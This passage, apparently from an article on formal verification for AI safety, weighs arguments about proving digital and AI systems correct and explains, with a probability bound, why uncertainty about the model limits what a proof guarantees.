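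Supporters also point to digital systems, where the model matches the real system much more closely. Whether one program can read another's memory depends mostly on the code and the processor that runs it. Testing also protects digital systems less well, because attackers deliberately search for the rare inputs that testers missed. Sceptics answer that chip designers still prove only small parts of their designs correct, even though they have strong reasons to prove more and work with simple digital logic. AI tools may reduce the effort of writing proofs, as the AI-written proofs for lean-zip suggest.

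Cheaper proofs would not answer Dickson's main objection, since the uncertainty about the model would remain. By the rules of probability,

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, given that the model is right) + P(the model is wrong).

If a proof limits the first term to 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model omits something important, the total limit is still about 1 in 1,000. The calculation resembles Rushby's account of conventional software, in which confidence depends on the probability that a program is perfect. For an aircraft's attitude function, engineers can base their confidence in the model on well-understood physics and decades of flight. For an AI that acts in many settings, they would have to find comparable evidence for each setting.
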